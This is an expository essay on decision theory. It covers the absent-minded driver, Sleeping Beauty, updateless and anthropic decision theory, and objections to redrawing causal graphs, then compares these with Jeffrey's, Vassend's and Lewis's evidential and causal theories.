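Suppose the driver has no coin and plans always to drive on. This plan takes the driver past both exits on every trip, so when an exit comes up, it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and driving on is worth only 1, so the driver wants to turn off. But a driver who turns off at exits never reaches the second one, so this must be the first, where turning off is worth 0. The driver now wants to drive on again, and the reasoning repeats. Yet the driver has learned nothing on the road, because an exit was certain to come up.

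A coin doesn't remove the difficulty. Over many trips, a driver who drives on with probability p reaches the first exit once per trip and the second exit p times per trip. The probability that the present exit is the first is therefore

1/(1 + p),

which is 3/5 for the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein let the driver hold this belief fixed and choose a new p, to be used at this exit and at any later one. The value of doing so is

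0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

Keeping to p = 2/3 gives 1.6, but switching to p = 1/3 gives 1.8, so the driver wants to abandon the plan. The only plan the driver would keep after this kind of comparison is to drive on with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated in advance.

This reasoning is mistaken, because a driver who would switch to p = 1/3 at the second exit would already have switched at the first. The driver would then use p = 1/3 for the whole trip, which has an expected payoff of 1, and the probability of being at the first exit would be 3/4 instead of 3/5.

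An obvious repair is to let the belief change with p. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) shows that the expected payoff is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at about 1.67 when p ≈ 0.53. But evaluated in advance, p = 0.53 is worth only about 1.28, so using the repaired formula is still worse than following the plan made in the bar.

The numerator is exactly twice V(p) because the formula averages over visits to exits, and every trip with a nonzero payoff visits both exits. The formula therefore counts each payoff twice, then divides by the average number of visits, 1 + p. This division is the mistake, because it lets a plan score well by making fewer visits, which doesn't in itself help the driver get home.

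The belief itself is sound. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes someone riding in a car that turns off at each exit with probability 1/2. At the start and at each exit, the passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the passenger should think it 2/3 likely that this is the first, which makes the chance 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so a ticket gains $3.33 on average. The passenger should buy at exits, because doing so gains an average of $5 per trip. Half the trips end with one losing ticket, a quarter with two losing tickets and a quarter with two winning ones. Counting visits is correct here because the passenger buys a ticket on every visit, whereas the driver's trip pays off only once.

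### What the driver controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry agree that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny that the two conflict. They assume that a driver at one exit decides only what happens there, not at the other exit, "where he isn't", as Piccione and Rubinstein report in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997).

On this view, the driver should treat the probability of driving on at the other exit as settled. Call it c. Since the driver expects to use c at any exit, this one is the first with probability 1/(1 + c). Turning off pays 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first. Driving on pays 1 at the second exit, and at the first it leads to a gamble worth 4(1 − c) + c. So the two acts are worth:

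- turning off: 4c/(1 + c)
- driving on: (4 − 2c)/(1 + c)

If c is 2/3, driving on and turning off both have an expected payoff of 8/5, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. If c is lower, driving on is strictly better, and if c is higher, turning off is strictly better. So 2/3 is the only probability the driver can expect to use without having a reason to change it.

The two acts differ in expected payoff by (4 − 6c)/(1 + c), and 4 − 6c is the slope of V at c. The slope is zero at the best plan, so the acts tie there. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that, given beliefs that count visits in this way, any plan that is best in advance also passes the test in which the agent varies only its present act.

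One of Schwarz's objections is that it is hard to see what entitles a driver to be sure that c is 2/3, since a driver who is sure of this finds that every coin is worth 8/5 and knows that the same will be true at the other exit. Schwarz also claims, mistakenly, that the method finds no answer if the first exit leads to a motel worth 1 instead of to the disastrous area. The best plan is then p = 1/2, and the method allows it, because with c = 1/2 turning off and driving on are both worth 2.

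The difficulty is more serious when the driver has no coin. If c is 1, turning off is better, and if c is 0, driving on is better, so neither act is stable, even though planning in the bar still gives a clear answer (drive on, for a payoff of 1). Aumann and colleagues find the case without a coin uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that rational choice is always choice from a given set of options, and nothing guarantees that a coin is among them. They also ask why the driver should assume that changing their act now has no bearing on what they will do when the same circumstances come up again. After reading all the responses to their paper, they were "still confused about its resolution".

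### Ten days of envelopes

The same difficulty can arise even when a second occasion is certain to come. In a ten-day game, an agent picks a red or a blue envelope every morning and keeps what is inside. One holds $1,000 and the other is empty. A pill then erases the agent's memory of the day. On the first day, the money is in the red envelope with probability 60%. On the other nine days, it is in whichever envelope the agent did *not* pick on the first day.

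Let p be the probability of picking red. In thousands of dollars, the first day is worth 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. On any later day, the agent wins by picking a different colour from the one it picked on the first day, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The total for ten days is

0.4 + 0.2p + 18p(1 − p).

Always picking red earns $600 and always picking blue earns $400. The best p is 91/180, just over a half, which earns about $5,000. With n later days and a first-day advantage of z for red, the best p is 1/2 + z/(4n), so the advantage hardly matters when n is large.

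In this game, today is the first day with probability 1/10 whatever the agent does, so its belief about location stays the same, but its belief about the envelopes on the table changes with how it chooses. An agent that always picks red should expect to find the red envelope empty 94% of the time. If it tosses a fair coin and the coin selects red, the envelope is empty only 49% of the time. Knowing which envelope the agent is holding therefore isn't enough to say how likely the money is to be inside, because that also depends on how the agent chose it.

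Varying only today's choice also works here. If the agent picks red with probability p on the other days, red is better than blue today by 0.02 + 1.8(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 91/180. But to calculate this, the agent has to consider whether today is the first day, what it did on the first day if it isn't, and what it will do later if it is, none of which it has to consider when calculating the sum for the whole ten days.

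### One algorithm, two exits

A UDT agent always calculates the expected payoff for the whole problem. In Dai's format, the driver's trip is a program that runs the decision algorithm S at the first exit and, if S returns "drive on", runs it again at the second. Each run receives a fresh random string as input, which serves as the coin. The payoff is 0 if the first run returns "turn off", 4 if the second does, and 1 if neither does. The agent picks the mapping from strings to acts that has the highest average payoff over all pairs of strings. That mapping returns "turn off" for a third of the strings and has an average payoff of 4/3. Without a coin, both runs get the same input, and the best output is "drive on".

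This calculation never uses the probability of being at the first exit. The agent is S, which runs up to twice, rather than either of those runs, and "Which exit is this?" would be a question about a particular run. The agent is still unsure of the random strings, but their probabilities are the same whatever mapping it picks, as Savage required of states. If there are several candidate worlds, the agent also needs prior weights for them, which can be read as beliefs or as degrees of caring about each world.

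The agent also no longer has second thoughts at the exit. "Switch to 1/3" is itself a possible output of S, and if S returns it at one exit, it returns it at both. The agent therefore values the switch at 1, not 1.8.

The UDT agent repeats the calculation made in the bar, so as far as the recommended act goes, it is fair to say that UDT simply declares the answer from the bar correct. Hardly anyone disputes that answer, though. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and most of the replies they survey also arrive at 2/3. They disagree about what reasoning should lead a driver on the road to the same answer. According to UDT, being on the road makes no difference to what the driver is choosing.

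### Deciding without a probability of being here

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) takes the same approach to a puzzle about belief. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake up whatever happened. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. The driver above, who counted visits to exits, reasoned like a thirder.

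Armstrong sets the question aside and asks what she should do. At each awakening, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose that she cares about the total that all her awakenings earn. If her policy is to pay £x, she buys two winning coupons after tails and one losing coupon after heads, for an expected total of

0.5 × 2(1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. Now suppose she regards the awakenings as separate people and cares about their average earnings. The policy is then worth 0.5(1 − x) + 0.5(−x) = 0.5 − x, and she should buy only below £1/2. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but both use only the fair coin's probability of 1/2. They differ in what they value.

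Sleeping Beauty's bets don't reveal her beliefs, even when her values are known. Armstrong points out that an evidential agent who is a halfer generally acts like a causal agent who is a thirder. The evidential halfer gives less weight to tails than the causal thirder does, but she counts her choice as determining what she does at both tails awakenings, and the two differences cancel out.

The driver problem has the same pattern. The causal agent needed thirder beliefs to be content with p = 2/3. Schwarz shows that an evidential agent with halfer beliefs gets 4p − 3p² at the exit, the same formula as in the bar, and concludes that halfers face no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein object that halfers can be exploited. If Beauty is offered a bet at every awakening that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails, a halfer who considers each bet on its own accepts. She then loses $2 half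 the time and wins $1.10 the other half, an average loss of 45 cents. But a halfer who takes both acceptances into account, as an evidential agent would, foresees the loss and refuses.

The coupon calculation assumes that all the awakenings decide alike. To extend it to agents that aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical agents, "We will decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "We will decide in opposite ways" isn't, because they would reason to the same decision even if they believed it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would also accept it, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

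Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. It is incomplete for agents with different interests. They may disagree about which linking to adopt, because each gains more from a different one. Armstrong assumes they have agreed on some way to share the gains.

### Getting the best policy from causal reasoning

If causal reasoning with thirder beliefs gives the right answer for the driver, it might also do so in problems with predictors, which would make policies unnecessary. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine the extent to which this works in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

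An old suggestion about Newcomb's problem is that the predictor may work by simulating the agent, in which case an agent looking at the two boxes can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it isn't, taking one box forgoes $1,000. An agent that gives each possibility probability 1/2 therefore finds one-boxing better by $499,500 in expectation, on purely causal grounds. Here the agent influences either the prediction or the act, depending on whether it is the simulation, whereas in UDT one choice settles both.

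Thirder beliefs matter here as well. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability s and otherwise guesses at random. Judged in advance, one-boxing is the better policy if s is above 0.001, the value at which the predictor is right 50.05% of the time. A causal thirder gives probability s/(1 + s) to being the simulation and starts taking one box at the same threshold. A causal halfer gives it only s/2 and keeps taking both boxes until the predictor is right about 50.1% of the time.

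Cooper and colleagues then consider any problem in which parts of the world, which they call dependants, act with probabilities that depend on the agent's own. If every dependant is an exact copy of the agent, Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem already covers the case. For the rest, the results turn on how smoothly a dependant responds to changes in the agent's policy:

| Dependant's response | What causal reasoning can do |
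|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | Treat the dependant as running a fixed number of simulations of the agent; the best policy passes the causal test |
| Differentiable | Use beliefs fitted to small changes around the agent's policy; the best policy passes |
| Continuous | Approximate the problem ever more closely with simulations; policies that pass approach the best one |
| Discontinuous | In some problems, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy pass |

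The first row is restrictive because a simulator has access to only a sample of the agent's acts. For example, a dependant might be certain to cooperate if the agent tosses a fair coin and certain to defect if the agent always defects. A simulator can't behave like this because, however many times it runs the coin-tossing agent, there is some chance that every run comes out "defect", exactly as it would for the agent that always defects.

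In the differentiable case, the agent weights its belief that it is a given dependant by how strongly that dependant responds to its policy. With these beliefs, a policy passes the causal test exactly when expected utility, calculated in advance, has a zero or negative slope from that policy towards each act. The best policy always meets this condition, but other policies may meet it too.

The main example in the paper shows how bad the others can be. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, and Theodora has to choose on two awakenings with no memory of the first. Dorothea gets 3 if she cooperates and Theodora cooperates both times, and 5 if she defects and Theodora cooperates both times. Otherwise she gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability

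F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should think it 6/7 likely that she is a simulation. Three policies pass the causal test. In advance, Dorothea's expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which gives their values:

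| Probability of cooperating | Value in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best possible policy. The middle one is the worst, and it passes because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. A causal agent with these beliefs could therefore settle on any of the three, and would need some further reason to choose the best. A UDT agent compares the values in the second column and cooperates 88% of the time.

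When responses are discontinuous, choosing different beliefs can't always prevent the failure. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a problem whose only best policy fails the causal test under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent may exist, the agent must give some probability to being that copy and regard its act as making the copy more likely to do the same. Second, it must give no probability to situations that can't arise under its policy. The positive results also need the dependants to randomise independently each time they act, and the paper shows that this assumption can't be dropped either.

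## The objection that the redrawn graph is a patch

UDT handles both the absent-minded driver and Newcomb's problem by finding something for the agent to choose, either a policy or the output of an algorithm, that doesn't affect any of the remaining probabilities. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a new problem may not contain anything with this property.

The comment appeared under a post arguing that Bayesian probability only approximates the right theory of uncertainty. The post's main example was the driver, whose probability of being at the first exit depends on the decision it is supposed to inform. The commenter thought that in all the problems the forum had collected against CDT, the agent's decisions and beliefs are likewise not independent, because whatever produces the agent's act is also linked to the world other than through the act. Under UDT, the agent draws a graph containing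 the algorithm instead of the act, which restores independence. The commenter said this felt "like a patch rather than a full solution".

The commenter compared the redrawn graph to a trick from statistics. Someone with correlated data but no method for handling correlation might replace the variables with weighted sums of them and hope that the sums are uncorrelated. If they are, the analysis can go ahead, but the person still has no method for correlated data, and the trick may not work on the next data set. The commenter would have preferred a theory that directly handles beliefs that depend on the decision.

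Someone replied by asking for a decision problem in which the trick fails, and added that the analogy undermines the objection, because a linear change of variables can always remove correlation. The commenter agreed and changed the analogy to data points in a narrow band around a circle, where no linear change of variables makes the two coordinates independent, but switching to polar coordinates does. The commenter also guessed that a counterexample to UDT would need links between the algorithm and the world like those between the act and the world in Newcomb's problem, but didn't construct one.

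### Uncorrelated and independent

The reply was correct about correlation. Suppose an ice-cream seller records each day's temperature X and sales Y, and sales rise with temperature. The covariance of X and Y measures how far they rise and fall together along a straight line. To remove it, the seller can subtract from each day's sales the part that the temperature predicts, by replacing Y with Y − bX, where b = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Then

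Cov(X, Y − bX) = Cov(X, Y) − b · Var(X) = 0.

This works for any two variables with finite variances, as long as X varies at all, so it takes no luck.

Uncorrelated variables can still be strongly dependent. One example is a set of random points whose distance from the centre is between 0.95 and 1.05, with every direction equally likely. The horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y have zero covariance, because each point (x, y) is as likely as its mirror image (−x, y). Each coordinate exceeds 0.8 about a fifth of the time. If they were independent, both would exceed 0.8 about 4% of the time, but they never do, because such a point would be more than 1.13 from the centre.

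No further linear change removes the dependence. The only invertible linear changes that keep the covariance at zero rotate or reflect the axes and then stretch each one separately. Rotating or reflecting the band leaves it unchanged, and stretching an axis only changes its units, so the new coordinates are as dependent as the old ones. Polar coordinates remove the dependence because they aren't linear. If the distance from the centre has the same distribution in every direction, a point's direction gives no information about its distance.

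One might think that this too was lucky, since most data don't lie on a circle. But there is a method that works for any pair of continuous variables, and anyone who has seen a child's growth chart knows it. Older children tend to be taller, so height depends on age. A child's height *percentile for their age* doesn't, since a tenth of children are in the bottom tenth at every age. In general, let F(y | x) be the probability that Y is at most y when X = x, and define

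W = F(Y | X).

Whatever the value of X, W is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is independent of X. The change also loses no information, because age and percentile together determine height.

So if nonlinear changes are allowed, a suitable variable always exists, and there are usually many. For the points in the band, one can use direction and distance, or keep x and replace y with its percentile among points with the same x. The two variables in each pair are independent, and the distribution alone gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

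### Independent columns for Newcomb's problem

Neither commenter applied this construction to decision theory. Doing so makes the objection look misdirected, because independence is too easy to get.

Nozick's columns, "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", are independent of the act only because the predictor is equally accurate about both acts. Suppose instead that it is right about 99% of one-boxers but only 90% of two-boxers. The probability of "predictor right" is now different in each row, so Savage's formula no longer applies to that table. A percentile-like variable repairs it. Let N be a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the act. Say that the opaque box is full for a one-boxer if N is below 0.99, and full for a two-boxer if N is below 0.10. This reproduces the predictor's record exactly and sorts the possibilities into three columns:

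| | Full either way (10%) | Full only if one box (89%) | Empty either way (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. N doesn't have to correspond to anything in the predictor's workings. One could equally say that the box is full for a two-boxer when N is 0.90 or more. The columns would then be "full only if one box" (90%), "full either way" (9%) and "full only if both boxes" (1%). This describes the problem differently but gives the same expected values.

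The values agree because any columns of this sort give the evidential answer. If the payoff depends only on the act and N, and N is probabilistically independent of the act, then

E[U | A = a] = Σ P(n | a) · U(a, n) = Σ P(n) · U(a, n).

(For a continuous N, the sums run over columns.) This is why the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* can treat EDT as Savage's formula with probabilistically independent states. Such states are always available, so an evidential agent can put any problem it faces in Savage's form.

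The three columns have the same form as the ones that corrected the student's reasoning: "I pass either way", "I pass only if I study" and "I fail either way". It is sensible to believe "I pass only if I study", since studying helps people pass, but "the box is full only if I take one box" is harder to make sense of when the box is already full or empty.

The same construction can be applied to Nozick's man who doesn't know which of two men, S or T, is his father, but there it gives the wrong answer. Suppose he would be 80% confident that his father is S, who carried the fatal gene, if he became an academic, and 30% confident if he played baseball. His columns are "S either way" (30%), "S only if I become an academic" (50%) and "T either way" (20%). These probabilities are the same for both careers, so the table meets the requirement of probabilistic independence. If dying young is worth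 −100 to him and an academic career is worth an extra 10, academia comes to −70 and baseball to −30, so by this table he should play baseball. But baseball comes out ahead only because of the middle column, which describes something impossible, since a career can't determine who someone's father was.

Causal theorists avoid this by requiring states to be causally independent of the choice, as "full" and "empty" are. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) calls the two-boxer a "Realist", who holds that a free choice is independent of a prediction already made.

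The Realist must mean that the choice doesn't affect the forecast, even though the choice is evidence about the forecast. The two can't be probabilistically independent. If the player takes one box with probability p and the predictor independently forecasts one-boxing with probability q, the forecast is right with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 1/2 when p = 1/2, which contradicts the 99% accuracy in the story.

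### What else the variable has to do

UDT changes the rows of the table as well as the columns, since the agent now chooses a rule or an output instead of an act. A good replacement for the act must be something the agent really chooses, must have effects on the world that the agent can work out, and must cover everything the choice changes. These requirements are much harder to meet than independence, and a replacement can fail any of them while keeping independence.

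In the case of the man and his father, the rows could be "my father is S" and "my father is T". The remaining uncertainties, such as whether the gene was passed on, can then have the same probabilities in both rows, and T is clearly better. But nobody can choose his father. In the graph, the father influences both the act and the payoff, just as the agent's rule does in Newcomb's problem, so being upstream of the act isn't enough to make a variable a suitable object of choice. A defender of UDT can say that thinking about the boxes determines what the agent's algorithm returns, while thinking about careers doesn't determine anyone's ancestry. That is a substantial claim about agents, and no change of variables could establish it.

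The causal theorist can reply that the predictor examined the agent before the agent saw the boxes, so the rule the predictor found is as much a part of the past as the father is. This objection is easy to raise when we talk of intervening on a rule, because a rule sounds like a trait that an agent has or lacks. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent chooses the output of a computation that it is carrying out now, even if the predictor carried it out earlier. The question is then whether the present run can determine what the earlier run returned.

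An agent also has to know how the world depends on what it chooses. A table of past acts and forecasts doesn't show this, and neither does the variable N constructed from it. The table and N could be the same whether the predictor studies the agent's reasoning or, like Sjölander's, uses only age, sex and education.

In UDT, this knowledge goes into the mathematical intuition, which gives each output its own probabilities for the execution histories. This is closer to Jeffrey's repair of the student's table, in which each row has its own probabilities, than to Savage's original formula. Only the weights of the world-programs stay fixed. If the agent could calculate how every program would run given a particular output, it would assign probability 1 to a single set of histories, and only the fixed weights would remain. A real agent can't do this, so some of its uncertainty about mathematics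 still varies with the output it is considering. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai assumed that maximising expected utility is the right way to handle such uncertainty, but called this a "temporary placeholder" until someone works out how to handle it.

The driver's case shows that an agent who chooses a policy and uses a variable independent of it can still get the wrong answer if the variable leaves out something that the choice changes. Suppose the rows are complete plans, as UDT recommends, and p is the probability of driving on at an exit. The exit in front of the driver is the second one with probability p/(1 + p). Let N be drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and let the exit be the second one if N is below p/(1 + p). N is independent of the plan, so Savage's formula applies. It gives (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), the formula that earlier led the driver to a worse plan than the one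 made in the bar. The answer is wrong because the plan also changes how many exits the driver visits, while N describes only one visit. UDT gets the right answer because its columns describe whole trips.

UDT 1.0 also left out what a second copy would do on a different input, and UDT 1.1 fixed this by having the agent choose a policy. FDT has had a similar fix. In the discussion *In the authors’ preferred formalization of FDT, agents actually iterate over policies*, a critic who had raised a problem that FDT seemed to get wrong accepts that FDT can solve it by adding a policy node "upstream of every individual FDT decision" and intervening on that node. The critic was a little disappointed that the original paper hadn't formulated FDT this way.

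The redrawn graph does look like a patch, since theorists replaced a variable that failed with one further up the graph. But the change has some justification apart from its success, because choosing policies adds options without taking any away. Policies are also a natural place to stop, because a complete policy specifies what the agent does on every input it could receive. A policy would still leave something out if payoffs depended on another feature of the agent, such as how long it takes to decide.

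### Dependence that has only moved

Another LessWrong post, about what it means to decide in a deterministic world, led to a related complaint. If each brain state allows only one choice, comparing two choices means comparing two complete worlds, including any differences in their pasts. Usually one can ignore those differences. The author thinks Newcomb-like problems are the ones where one can't, because the past includes a prediction of the choice.

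A reader suggested that UDT deals with this by having the agent decide before it takes any observations into account. The author answered that the policy still affects the prediction, which in turn affects what the policy earns. UDT keeps the link between the decision and the world, though it may represent that link differently.

The redrawn graph does move the dependence from the columns to the outcomes, but Savage required only the columns to be independent of the choice. The outcomes have to depend on it, or the agent would have nothing to decide. The student's table failed because "will pass" was a column, and it worked once passing became part of the outcome in each cell. UDT does the same with the forecast, treating "the predictor foresees one-boxing" as part of what happens if the agent has a certain rule and leaving only the predictor's mistakes in the columns. This is the usual remedy,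 so the objection holds only if the forecast isn't a consequence of the choice, as a causal theorist believes.

The author's own proposal does something similar. It models the decision as if someone outside all the universes were picking one of them. The predictor forecasts what the person inside will do but knows nothing of the outsider, so the outsider can treat its own choice as independent of everything else. It then picks the universe in which the person takes one box and finds a million dollars. But no such outsider exists, so the proposal still needs a reason why the person in front of the boxes should choose as the outsider would, just as UDT needs a reason why that person should choose as if choosing a rule.

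### Whether the correlation runs through the algorithm

The best reply to the charge of patching is that, in the known cases, the correlation does come from the algorithm. One can construct N from a table of frequencies without knowing anything about predictors, whereas the algorithm is already part of each problem's description. The predictor in Newcomb's problem studies how the agent decides, the absent-minded driver uses the same procedure at both exits, and the twin in the prisoner's dilemma runs the same source code. UDT's variable is also fixed before the problem is known, while a statistician hoping for a lucky transformation has to search again for each new set of data.

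This reply has the advantage of being falsifiable. Suppose a large group of agents all follow the rule of tossing a fair coin in front of the boxes and taking one box on heads. If the predictor's forecasts depend only on the rule, they should match what these agents do about half the time. If they match much more often, the predictor has some other source of information, perhaps about the coins, and the rule doesn't account for the whole correlation. Assigning rules at random would be a further test. No comparable experiment could count against N, because one can construct a variable like it to fit any data.

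The reply covers only problems in which the choice is linked to the world through the algorithm. It does not rule out a counterexample in which the algorithm is correlated with the world in some other way, which is where the commenter suggested looking.

It also raises a question about who is choosing. In *notes on can you control the past*, the opaque box is full because "The Algorithm" takes one box, and the person facing the box is more than that algorithm, with sensations and memories that the predictor never looked at. The notes compare this to two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, the other works out whether 1331 is prime, which involves checking 7. The two calculations share a step, and that step explains the bet, but it would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet.

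According to the notes, the algorithm, not the person, controlled the past. This supports UDT's choice of variable, since the algorithm is the shared step and the correlation runs through it. It also weakens the claim that the agent chooses that variable, at least if "the agent" means the whole person. Dai avoids this difficulty by addressing the theory to the algorithm from the start, which leaves out the longer calculation. A human reader who wants advice about boxes has to decide whether to identify with the short calculation or the long one.

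## Theories in which beliefs may depend on the act

The LessWrong commenter who called UDT a patch wanted a theory that works directly with beliefs that depend on the decision. Philosophers had already built several such theories in which the agent still chooses an act. The oldest, Richard Jeffrey's, drops the requirement that beliefs be independent of the act.

### Jeffrey's theory

In Savage's table, only states have probabilities. Jeffrey treated acts and states alike as propositions, so that "I take one box" has a probability and a utility just as "it will rain" does. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if it is true. For an act A and any set of states of which exactly one is actual,

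U(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A and S), summed over the states.

Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer whichever set of states one uses. Unlike Savage's, it favours one box in Newcomb's problem whether the columns of the decision table are "full" and "empty" or "predictor right" and "predictor wrong". The states can even be the outcomes themselves. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of choosing between £10 for certain and a coin toss that pays £20 on heads, where nobody tosses the coin if you take the £10. "Heads" and "tails" are awkward columns for this table because the coin is not tossed in one of the rows. With Jeffrey's formula, you can instead ask how likely each sum of money is given each choice, and both choices have an expected value of £10.

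This is what the commenter asked for, since the agent never has to find a suitable variable. A direct argument also supports the theory. An act's expected utility is now the same as its desirability, so anyone who rejects the theory has to say that a rational agent sometimes picks an act it finds less desirable than another available act. The drawback is that P(S | A) includes every correlation between act and state, even the one between a man's career and who his father was.

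*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes a further problem for evidential decision theory. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time foresaw that she would take only A, and nothing otherwise. The evidential expected utility is 9 for taking A alone and 2 for taking both, so she types "A" into a computer. Before anyone acts on her instruction, she sees what is in the boxes. If A is empty, taking both is worth $1 and taking A is worth nothing. If A holds $10, taking both is worth $11 and taking A is worth $10. So Mary knew while she was typing that she would soon wish she had typed "both". An agent who follows causal decision theory can't foresee a reversal like this, because its expected future probabilities equal its present ones. That equality need not hold for probabilities conditional on an act, which evidential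 decision theory uses. An evidential theorist can reply that the regret is minor, since Mary will most likely see $10 in A and wish only for the extra $1.

### Leaving the computer alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that Jeffrey's formula also gets ordinary cases wrong, with no predictor in sight. Your computer freezes now and then, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone. The natural reasoning is that leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, and that tampering will make it less likely to work. If W means that the computer works all next week, the evidential version of this reasoning is

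P(W | leave it) = P(W) and P(W | tamper) < P(W).

But P(W) is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to take each action. If there is any chance that you will tamper, P(W) must be lower than P(W | leave it), so the two claims can't both be true.

The causal version avoids this problem. Vassend describes a machine in which one part normally follows a hidden part, and the machine works when their positions match. Suppose the hidden part is equally likely to be in either of two positions and the other part follows it 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time when left alone. Forcing the other part into either position by hand removes the arrow from the hidden part to it, and the machine then works only half the time. Doing nothing leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged, so P(W) describes the undisturbed machine, and both claims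 are true.

Vassend says that the proof against the evidential theory doesn't require agents to have probabilities for their own acts, only that their other beliefs be consistent with *some* such probabilities. That requirement is reasonable, since a student who gives herself a 20% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't can't consistently be 90% confident of passing. But it isn't enough for the proof. The two claims about the computer are consistent if you are certain to leave it alone, because P(W) and P(W | leave it) are then equal. To get a contradiction, Vassend has to add that tampering has a probability above zero. That is natural for someone who is still deciding, but it is an assumption about the probabilities of one's own acts.

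An evidential theorist can also give up the first claim. Suppose the computer, left to itself, gets through two weeks in three without freezing. This record is evidence for P(W | leave it) = 2/3, not for P(W). If tampering would lower the chance to 1/3 and you are 10% likely to tamper, then

P(W) = 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63.

The computer is still more likely to work conditional on being left alone, so the theory gives the right advice. Vassend objects to this reply because it means you can't form an opinion about the computer without forming one about your own behaviour. That is true, but it is hard to see why it is a fault, since someone who may tinker with a computer this week should be a little less sure that it will work.

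Vassend has a better point about where the conditional probabilities come from. If an evidential theorist may use any probabilities, including ones worked out from a causal graph, the theory can copy causal decision theory in every problem by setting P(S | A) equal to the probability of S under do(A). So the theory needs some restriction on how agents arrive at their conditional probabilities, and Jeffrey's formula doesn't supply one. The formula is general partly because it leaves the hardest question, how the world depends on the act, to whoever assigns the probabilities. Dai's "mathematical intuition" leaves the same question open in UDT.

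### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

David Lewis kept the probabilities fixed and changed the columns. In this version of causal decision theory, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

Each K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on its actions. In Newcomb's problem, one K is "the opaque box is full whatever I do" and the other is "it is empty whatever I do". For the student, a K might be that she would have a 90% chance of passing if she studied and a 20% chance if she didn't. Lewis took each K to consist of such conditionals, one for each act, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

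The student's chance of passing depends on the act, but K already specifies how. P(K) is the same in both rows because studying only determines which of K's conditionals applies. Lewis therefore restores independence by changing the columns, while UDT changes the rows. Anyone who considers UDT a patch because it changes a variable should say the same of Lewis's theory.

Lewis's columns exist only if there is a fact about what the chances would have been under acts that the agent never performs. Gallow quotes Lewis as accepting an assumption of this sort "not without misgivings". Earlier causal theories made the stronger assumption that there is a fact about what the outcome itself would have been. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100"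 are both false and have probability zero. The bet then has an expected value of zero, so those theories wrongly allow you to take it. Lewis avoids this problem by using chances.

Howard Sobel and James Joyce weakened even Lewis's assumption. For each act A, they move the probability of each possible world in which the agent doesn't perform A to the most similar worlds in which the agent does. This technique, called imaging, gives each act its own probability function, which the agent uses to average the utilities of whole worlds without needing the columns of a decision table.

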